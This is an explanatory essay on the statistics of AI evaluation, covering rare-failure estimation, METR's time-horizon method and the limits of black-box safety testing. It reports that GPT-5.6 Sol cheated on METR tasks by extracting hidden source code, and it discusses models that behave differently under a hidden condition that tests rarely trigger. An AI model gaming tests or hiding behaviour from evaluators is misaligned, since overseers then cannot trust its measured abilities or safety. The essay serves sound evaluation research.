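Some safety tests sample only a few answers per prompt, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often the prompt elicits harmful ones. If a prompt produces three harmless answers in a row, the 95% upper bound on its elicitation probability is still 63%. A prompt that elicits a harmful answer 5% of the time will pass a three-answer test 86% of the time.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and setting it to zero amounts to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then took 100 answers per prompt at temperature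 zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Many prompts that had seemed safe now produced occasional failures, and failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

The study doesn't report how many of the 81.7% later failed, so the size of the effect is unclear. Its definition of failure also includes incoherent text, which may be harmless.

Broadwater also found that the estimated failure rate increased with the number of answers, and concluded that short tests systematically underestimate it. That doesn't follow if the answers are independent, because three answers give a very noisy estimate of a prompt's failure rate, but one that is correct on average. With more answers, only the share of prompts with at least one failure has to rise. If the failure rate itself rose by more than chance would explain, later answers must have differed from earlier ones.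 Broadwater acknowledges in a companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), that independence is only an approximation, since repeated answers may share temporary conditions on the server. Intervals that assume independence may then be too narrow.

### Sampling from a worse model

Plain sampling requires many answers when harmful ones are rare. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, an evaluator needs about 100 harmful answers, which means sampling about a million answers to a single request.

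Importance sampling reduces this cost. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

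If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, every occurrence of that answer counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. Each model's probability of giving the answer can be calculated exactly by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens.

Suppose a request has only one possible harmful answer, which the original model gives 0.01% of the time and the altered model 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.01%, the original model's rate. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, we would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

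Real requests have many possible harmful answers, and the altered model may favour some but rarely give others. Suppose the original model gives two harmful answers, A and B, 0.005% of the time each, while the altered model gives A 20% of the time but B only 0.01% of the time. In 95% of tests with 500 answers, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.005%, half the true rate of 0.01%. In most of the others, B appears once with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is about 0.105%, ten times too high. The estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, but almost every test gives a figure that is too low. The evaluator would have little warning, because the results look as consistent as in the first example when B is absent.

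The altered model therefore has to resemble the original while misbehaving more often. Angell and colleagues make one by adjusting the original's internal activity as it writes, without retraining. They can also blend the altered model with the original or let the original finish the answer. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven, so they use a tenth of the requests to find a good compromise.

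### How accurate the estimates were

Most estimates from 1,000 answers by the altered model agreed closely with the rates Angell and colleagues had found in 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also tested two models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The method helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

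The check is weakest for the rarest behaviours. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 would get about one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and the exact 95% interval for a single harmful answer runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. An estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of five and still look reasonable compared with the sampled rate. The comparison also leaves out requests that got no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the method's lowest estimates could not be checked.

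Importance sampling had been applied to language models earlier. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which Angell and colleagues discuss, used it to estimate how often a prompt drawn from a given distribution leads to a particular output. The model's output was deterministic, so chance came only from the choice of prompt. Importance sampling could also replace the fixed-sentence proxy in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which would remove one source of error.

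The main practical obstacle is that the method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model does not. The method has also been demonstrated only on small models that answer immediately, and only for single requests.

Longer outputs may be a serious difficulty because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the two models accumulate. If the original gave each token a probability 1% higher than the altered model did, the weight of a 1,000-token answer would be about 21,000. Angell and colleagues show how to write the formula for models that reason before answering and for conversations with several turns, but they haven't tested either. A conversation would also require a simulated user.

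*Predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a different way to use a second model that misbehaves more often. The evaluator creates models partway between the two, measures the failure rate where failures are common, and extrapolates to the original. This could work for whole conversations because it needs only a pass-or-fail result for each one. But it relies on an observed straight-line relationship that may not hold in other settings, according to the post.

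### The same request in other words

A precise rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour on the topic. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword each of 313 requests 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. Grok-3 refused to reword four, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings.

Rewording a request often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the rate was 19%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

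To confirm the differences without importance sampling, the researchers took 100 requests and sampled 100 ordinary answers to each, using both the original wording and the worst rewording:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This comparison shows how much wording matters, but not that rewording a request tends to make it more dangerous. If all 26 versions of a request were equally likely to be the worst, the original would be the worst only 4% of the time. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. One request openly asked for help tricking a shop into giving a refund, while its rewording only admitted that the customer was at fault, so a model might reasonably help with the reworded version.

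Even so, sampling one wording many times can still badly underestimate the average rate across wordings. Suppose 24 wordings of a request each have an elicitation probability of one in a million and one has a probability of 10%. If people use all 25 equally often, the average is 0.4%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random has a 96% chance of picking one of the 24, and could sample it ten million times and report a very precise rate that is 4,000 times too low. Miller's formula implies the same, because more answers per prompt reduce only the variance within prompts.

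Testing several wordings of a request gives a much better idea of how a model will respond to other wordings than testing one does. Angell and colleagues made successful forecasts from 30% of the rewordings, which supports this, but only for new wordings of requests already tested. If they split the rewordings at random, the chance that a particular request had none of its 25 in the tested 30% is about one in 7,500. A harder test would leave all the wordings of some requests out of that 30%.

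### Bounds that hold for one prompt

An importance-sampling estimate is not guaranteed to be close to the truth. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for guaranteed bounds on the elicitation probability of a single prompt. The simplest is the exact interval used earlier for the network attacks, which holds with a stated confidence if the answers are independent. If all 10,000 sampled answers are harmless, for example, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.03%.

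A new method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. The model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. A search program looks for branches that lead to harmful text and adds up their probabilities. If it finds three separate harmful answers with probabilities of 0.004%, 0.003% and 0.001%, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.008%, however many others the search has missed. The program stops extending a branch as soon as the text is harmful, because nothing that follows can undo the harm, and counts all the continuations of that branch towards the total.

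The program uses the model's internal activity to choose which branches to explore. If this guidance is poor, the search will find fewer harmful answers, and the lower bound will be less useful but still correct. With importance sampling, a poorly chosen altered model can make the estimate wrong.

In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answers, which gave an exact interval of 0 to 10% for the rate. With the same budget, the search proved that the rate was at least about one in 750,000. The true rate could be anywhere from there to 10%, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude. The lower bound is enough to refute a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer to the prompt, but a developer needs a low upper bound to show that a model is safe.

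The search can't easily supply an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtract the total from 100%. But a model can phrase a refusal in very many ways, and the search would have to find most of them before the bound became low. For now, the upper bound has to come from sampling, and the usual way to lower it is to sample more answers.

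Certainty about the lower bound also depends on the judge. In three of the experiments, the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed words or phrases. In those cases, Nazeri and colleagues proved a minimum for how often the listed terms appear, which is a reasonable proxy for harm on some prompts and a poor one on others. Like importance sampling, the search requires access to the model's internals.

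### Choosing which prompt to sample next

With a fixed set of prompts, an evaluator can also get by with fewer answers by sampling more from the prompts where another answer would be most informative. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior* (2025), Longjohn and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for this that doesn't need access to the model's weights. Kher and colleagues extended it.

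Suppose the evaluator wants to know how many prompts a model handles correctly more than 90% of the time, and puts a separate flat prior on the success rate for each prompt. The model has succeeded in ten out of ten attempts at prompt A, which leaves a 31% probability that its true rate there is below 90%. It has succeeded in only two out of ten attempts at prompt B, so its rate there is almost certainly below 90%. Another attempt at B would add almost no information about the count, so the next attempt should go to A.

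The method makes this choice after every answer. If γ is the probability that a prompt's rate is below the threshold, the prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. For A this is 0.215. Another success would lower it to 0.203, while a failure would raise it to 0.225. A success is much more likely, so another answer would lower it by about 0.011 on average. The method picks the prompt with the largest expected fall.

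In tests on GAIA and ALFWorld, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than sampling every prompt equally often. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two models' answers, it needed less than half as many. It gave no advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, when the threshold was a refusal rate of 95%. GPT-4o mini refused most of these prompts nearly every time, so many needed repeated sampling to establish that their refusal rates were above 95%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, a few answers were enough for most prompts, and the method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers overall.

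Averaging all the answers together would give the uncertain prompts too much weight, because the method deliberately samples them more often. The evaluator can safely estimate a rate for each prompt and then combine the rates. The posterior for each prompt remains valid even though earlier results determined how often the evaluator sampled it, whereas an ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

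The savings would mostly disappear for very rare behaviours. Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence that a model refuses each prompt at least 99.99% of the time. Under a flat prior, that takes almost 30,000 refusals in a row for every prompt, regardless of the order in which the evaluator samples the prompts.

### When failures cluster in a few inputs

Researchers can also use importance sampling to choose prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, aim to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about ten million attempts to estimate a rate that low with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

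In one study, researchers wrote school maths problems as templates with changeable names and numbers, each giving about 100,000 versions, and found that failures were very unevenly spread. In one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (at low reasoning effort) occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers first drew versions at random, noted which names and numbers were common among the failures, and drew those more often in the next round. They then corrected for this by dividing each result by how many times more often they drew that version than random selection would.

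For example, suppose a certain number appears in 1% of versions, and the model fails 5% of those and none of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.05%. If half the sample contains that number, the model will fail 2.5% of the sampled attempts. Each version with the number is 50 times as common in the sample as it should be, so dividing 2.5% by 50 gives 0.05% again.

In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 156. On another template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. An ordinary benchmark would not show this difference, because both models would score almost 100%. These rates are for a majority vote among several answers, which removes many one-off mistakes. The vote also concentrates the remaining failures, which makes them easier to target. On one template, the reduction in attempts for Qwen rose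 from a factor of 3.7 with four votes to 16.4 with 16 votes.

Most of the measured rates were between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so measuring a rate of one in 100,000 remains a goal. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. The method needs some failures to guide its search, and at a rate of one in 100,000, a first round of 1,000 random versions has only a 1% chance of containing any. If failures were that rare and each failing version failed every time, a template with 100,000 versions would contain only one failing version.

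## METR's time horizon when few tasks are long enough

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Length here is the time a skilled person needs, and the model may finish much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the measure and put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

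By mid-2026, METR's time horizon estimates for the best models had reached many hours, but its test contained few tasks that long. The estimates for these models therefore depend heavily on how METR analyses a small number of results.

### From test results to a horizon

Since January 2026, METR has used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If two people succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the length is four hours. When METR has no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

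METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, the predicted probability of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. The probability is one half when t equals h, whatever β is. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, and it gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

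Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits both results, because 1/(1 + 1/4) is 80%. It predicts 94% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which here is one hour.

METR uses a bootstrap to get a 95% interval. The suite has about 80 task families, and for each resample METR draws 80 families at random with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. METR fits a new curve to each resample, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Any given family is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so the interval reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

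More attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow the interval. METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rate on the mixed tasks was one half, Miller's formula implies that replacing eight attempts per task with an unlimited number would reduce the standard error of the average success rate by only 3%.

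### Where the tasks run out

In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. They narrowed the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.8 to 21 hours down to 2.8 to 12 hours. But some of the estimates changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models released since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days.

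METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the suite now measures a slightly different quantity.

In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Despite the words "at least", the interval extends down to about half of 16 hours. The upper end is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so METR had no results from tasks that long to check it against.

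### What the curve adds to the data

Under the minimal-assumption approach, we might assume only that a model's success rate never rises as tasks get longer. If a model completes most tasks of 16 hours or more, its horizon is at least 16 hours. We can't set an upper limit on the horizon, because the model's success rate could drop to zero at 31 hours or stay high on tasks that take months.

Five tasks can't easily provide enough evidence for even the lower limit. Suppose these tasks are independent random draws from all tasks of at least 16 hours, and the model attempts each one once. If its true success rate on such tasks is 50% or less, it has at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of completing all five, and at most a 19% chance of completing at least four. The model would therefore have to complete all five to show with 95% confidence that its horizon is at least 16 hours. Completing 21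 of the 31 longest tasks would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that its horizon is at least eight hours.

The logistic curve gives an upper figure by assuming that the pattern among shorter tasks continues. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, and nobody has tested it on anything longer. If we ignore sampling error, the results show that its horizon is over four hours. Each of these curves fits both results exactly:

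| Curve | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Logistic in the logarithm of task length | 43 hours |
| Weibull | 32 hours |
| Logistic in task length | 9 hours |

The Weibull curve comes from the study of how long patients or machines survive, and here it treats failing a task as a death.

The logistic curve also has a maximum-entropy justification. We can give each tested task its own probability of success, and require these probabilities to reproduce the observed number of successes and the average logarithm of the length of the completed tasks. The most spread-out probabilities that do so lie on a logistic curve. But if the second requirement uses the average length instead, the horizon in the example falls from 43 hours to nine. Maximum entropy doesn't determine which average to use, just as it didn't determine the scale for forecasting the worst query.

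### Which choices matter most

In March, METR corrected an error in its calculation. Its software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the error had overstated the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) examined how much other choices matter. Most of its examples use Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was therefore the most sensitive to them:

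| Calculation | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Same slope for all models | about 8.3 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

Surprisingly, better results on short tasks can reduce the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower and push the 50% point further out. In the example with one-hour and four-hour tasks, the model's estimated horizon would fall from 43 hours to 14 if it completed 95% of the one-hour tasks instead of 90%.

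METR also tested how well each method predicted a model's results on task families left out of the fit. Using the same slope for all models gave the best predictions, apparently because fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. This is a good reason to take the figure of 8.3 hours seriously.

The drop with private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, a group of five long machine-learning tasks with public descriptions and solutions, on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these five. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

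Errors in task lengths are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest probably have lengths that are overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to no error. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR could not rule out reductions anywhere between zero and 60%.

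METR concludes that the choice of tasks is still the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and that reasonable alternatives generally give results within its published intervals. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the alternatives lower the horizon. Someone who accepts the correction for task lengths should probably move the whole interval down as well. However, the same alternatives often raise the 80% horizon, sometimes to twice the published value.

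### When the model cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
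| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. In ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The fitted horizons are 12, 23 and 141 hours respectively. The scoring of three attempts changes the horizon twelvefold because results on the longest tasks determine how quickly the fitted curve falls.

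The bootstrap doesn't include this uncertainty, since every resample uses the same scoring rule. When a model cheats, we don't learn whether it could have completed the task honestly, so its honest success rate is only partially identified, like the harm rate when some answers break off midway. More tests would not make the three estimates converge. In the invented example, the honest rate on 16-hour tasks could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, even before allowing for sampling error.

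Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on similar attempts where it didn't cheat. This is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving them out also discarded data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

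METR's standard rule suits a customer who wants the work done as instructed. It may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have completed the task without one. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could apply the same rule and get a different horizon.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so it relied little on the time-horizon measurement.

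### What other researchers found

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 26 models. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, which is a flexible curve, and in one version used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty. On all 12 of their measures, their point estimates predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's method that uses the same slope for every model.

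They found that task difficulty hardly changes between lengths of two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the competing curves nearly coincide over the range of the data, so the better fit is little help in predicting how those models would perform on longer tasks.

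A theory of why models fail on long tasks might justify extending the curve. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a model has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. A model that completes half of all four-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of eight-hour ones. Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the risk seemed to decline as a task went on.

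*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't establish this. Suppose half the tasks of every length carry a constant risk of failure that halves the model's success rate with each extra hour, while for the other half the rate halves every 16 hours. The model would then complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, a 73% success rate at one hour would mean only 0.6% at 16 hours. The risk is constant within each task, but it seems to decline because the tasks differ. Zhao shows that repeated attempts at the same tasks can help distinguish differences between tasks from a risk that declines within each one, but only under assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data.

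METR had already included the Weibull curve in its March analysis. That curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 11 hours and predicted results on unseen task families about as well as the standard curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly found that, on a set of mathematical programming problems, logistic and exponential curves ranked the models in much the same way and gave similar horizons. The paper describes the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than an account of how models fail.

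The 80% horizon is more sensitive to the statistical model. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which it changes by about a factor of ten depending on its definition. It can mean the task length at which a model completes 80% of attempts at a task of *typical* difficulty, or 80% of attempts at *randomly chosen* tasks. The second is shorter because some tasks are far harder for AI than their length suggests.

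Other critics focus on the number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where most of that year's frontier progress took place. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet is obviously more capable. But the overlap exaggerates the uncertainty about which model is better, because much of the variation between tasks cancels when two models attempt largely the same tasks.

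METR's researchers accept much of the criticism about precision. One of the original paper's authors told a critic in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, though he still believes in the core results.

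METR has since added longer tasks. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

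Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but timing a week-long task takes someone a week of work. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty as shorter ones. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 100 hours, for example, a small improvement in a model could more than triple its horizon.

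## Tests that do not resemble use

Even a large and careful test can mislead if it leaves out some of the situations the model will meet. Suppose an evaluator's prompts represent 90% of the population of use, and the model gives harmful answers to 1% of them. Nobody has tested the other 10%. If u is the behaviour rate there, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × u.

Since u, the rate of harmful answers in the untested part, could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. Under maximum entropy, harmful and harmless answers are equally likely on an untested occasion, so u is one half and the overall rate is 5.9%. A flat prior on u gives the same average, with a 95% credible interval of 1.2% to 10.7%. An evaluator who reports 1% assumes that the model behaves the same way in the untested part. A weaker assumption, that the rate there is at most five times as high,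 gives an overall rate of 0.9% to 1.4%.

More tests of the same kind hardly help. If the 1% came from five harmful answers in 500, sampling uncertainty widens the overall range to 0.3% to 12.1%. With 500 harmful answers in 50,000, the range is still 0.8% to 11.0%, and the maximum-entropy estimate stays at 5.9%. Ten prompts drawn at random from the neglected 10% would help more. If the model answered all ten harmlessly, the 95% upper bound on u would be 26%, and the top of the range from the 500-answer test would fall from 12.1% to about 4.7%.

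To do this, the evaluator has to know what the tests leave out. This is harder when a model's behaviour depends on something nobody thought to test.

### A hidden condition

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers models that behave differently when a hidden condition holds. The condition holds for a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of prompts in use. The evaluation is black-box, meaning the evaluator sees only the model's outputs.

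Imagine two models. One is always safe, and the other gives exactly the same answers unless the condition holds. If the evaluator draws m test prompts at random, the chance that none of them meets the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case both models produce the same evidence, so any estimate of the harm in use must be wrong for at least one of them. If L is the amount by which the condition raises the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, Srivastava proves that the expected error for the worse-estimated model is at least

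(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the condition holds for one test prompt in 10,000 and for 10% of use, and always leads the unsafe model to cause harm. After 1,000 test prompts, the lower bound on the error is 2.3 percentage points, but it could be twice as high. The two models' true rates of harm in use are 0 and 10%, so after a clean test an evaluator minimises the worst-case error by reporting 5%, which is wrong by 5 points for either model. Even the unsafe model has a 90% chance of a clean test, so the minimum error is about 4.5 points. Maximum entropy also gives 5% if it assigns a probability of one half to harm in the affected tenth of use.

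The bound weakens once the test is large enough that it is likely to include the condition. In this example, a test of 30,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including the condition at least once. If the condition never occurs in the test distribution, no number of prompts is enough.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator draws prompts at random from the test distribution and that the unsafe model gives no sign of the condition in its other answers. Srivastava's everyday examples are a chatbot tested on few toxic messages and a driverless car tested on few snowy roads. Such gaps are common, but an evaluator who thinks of snow can choose to test the car in it, so the assumptions are more realistic for conditions nobody has thought of.

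Srivastava also has a theorem for evaluators who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. It assumes that the prompts meeting the condition are scattered at random among all possible prompts, so every prompt the evaluator chooses has the same chance of meeting it. But this makes the condition as rare in use as in testing, and the minimum error in the example falls to about 0.002 percentage points. To get a condition that is common in use but hard to find by any strategy, Srivastava needs a further assumption from cryptography, that people in deployment hold a secret the evaluator lacks. This shows that such models could exist, but ordinary users hold no such secret, and Srivastava notes that the results don't imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions.

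With inside access, the evaluator could use a probe, which detects from the model's internal activity whether the condition holds. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't, then by Srivastava's theorem the evaluator would need about 62,000 samples from use, and as many test samples, to estimate the rate of harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But an evaluator who has random samples from use can run the model on them and count the harmful answers without a probe, and by the same inequality about 740 samples would be enough.

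The theorem also relies on a faulty formula to correct for the probe's mistakes. If the condition always causes harm, is the only cause of harm, and holds on 10% of occasions, the formula gives a 56% chance of harm under the condition instead of 100%. A probe might still be very valuable to an evaluator who has no samples from use, because it could reveal a condition that the tests never trigger, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

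### When a finite test is enough

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when one test can establish a model's average performance in many environments at once. An environment here is a setting with its own mix of requests, such as one customer's use of the model.

If a developer has 100 customers whose requests have nothing in common, it can't learn about one customer's results from another's, and it needs about 100 times as many tests as for a single customer. But if all the customers send coding and writing requests, only in different proportions, the developer can test both kinds equally often and reweight the results for each customer, as in importance sampling. For a customer who sends 80% coding requests, each coding result counts 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 times, and each writing result counts 0.4 times.

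Uneven weights make an estimate noisier. If p is the share of each kind of request in an environment and q is its share in the test, the noise depends on the sum of p²/q over all kinds. This sum is 1.36 for the customer with 80% coding requests, and it can't exceed 2 for any mix of the two kinds. For the 100 customers with nothing in common, it is 100. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests needed is at most proportional to the highest sum for any environment, under the best choice of q, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of environments. They call this highest sum minus one the χ²-radius.

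If a test devotes 0.1% of its prompts to requests that make up 10% of use, the same sum is 10.8, so the evaluator may need about 11 times as many prompts as in a test that matches use. If the test includes no such requests, the sum is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

This method requires the evaluator to know the full mix of requests in every environment, and Wu and colleagues leave more limited access to future work. They do allow for an environment that doesn't quite match any on the list. If changing 2% of its requests would make it match one, the behaviour rates in the two environments can differ by at most 2 percentage points. A developer might know the shares of broad categories such as coding and writing, but nobody can calculate how often users will send each possible prompt. So in practice, the guarantee depends on whether the requests within each category are similar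 across customers.

Averages are also easier to establish than rules. To verify that a program always adds correctly or never breaks a constraint, an evaluator has to rule out even a few failures. Wu and colleagues study this problem using Boolean circuits, simple programs that take a string of ones and zeros and return a single one or zero. An output of one counts as a failure.

An input of 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion possible values. One program never fails, while another fails on a single block of 275,000 consecutive inputs at an unknown place. An evaluator who makes a million queries has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block, so no strategy can reliably tell the programs apart with that many queries. The theorem doesn't require a complicated program, because the failing one only has to check whether its input lies between two numbers.

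Testing is still useful. The faulty program fails on only one input in four million. If a million random queries produced no failures, a tester could correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million. The theorem rules out certifying that there are no failures, or almost none. This limit matters mainly when a few failures would be serious or when the inputs that cause them are common in use.

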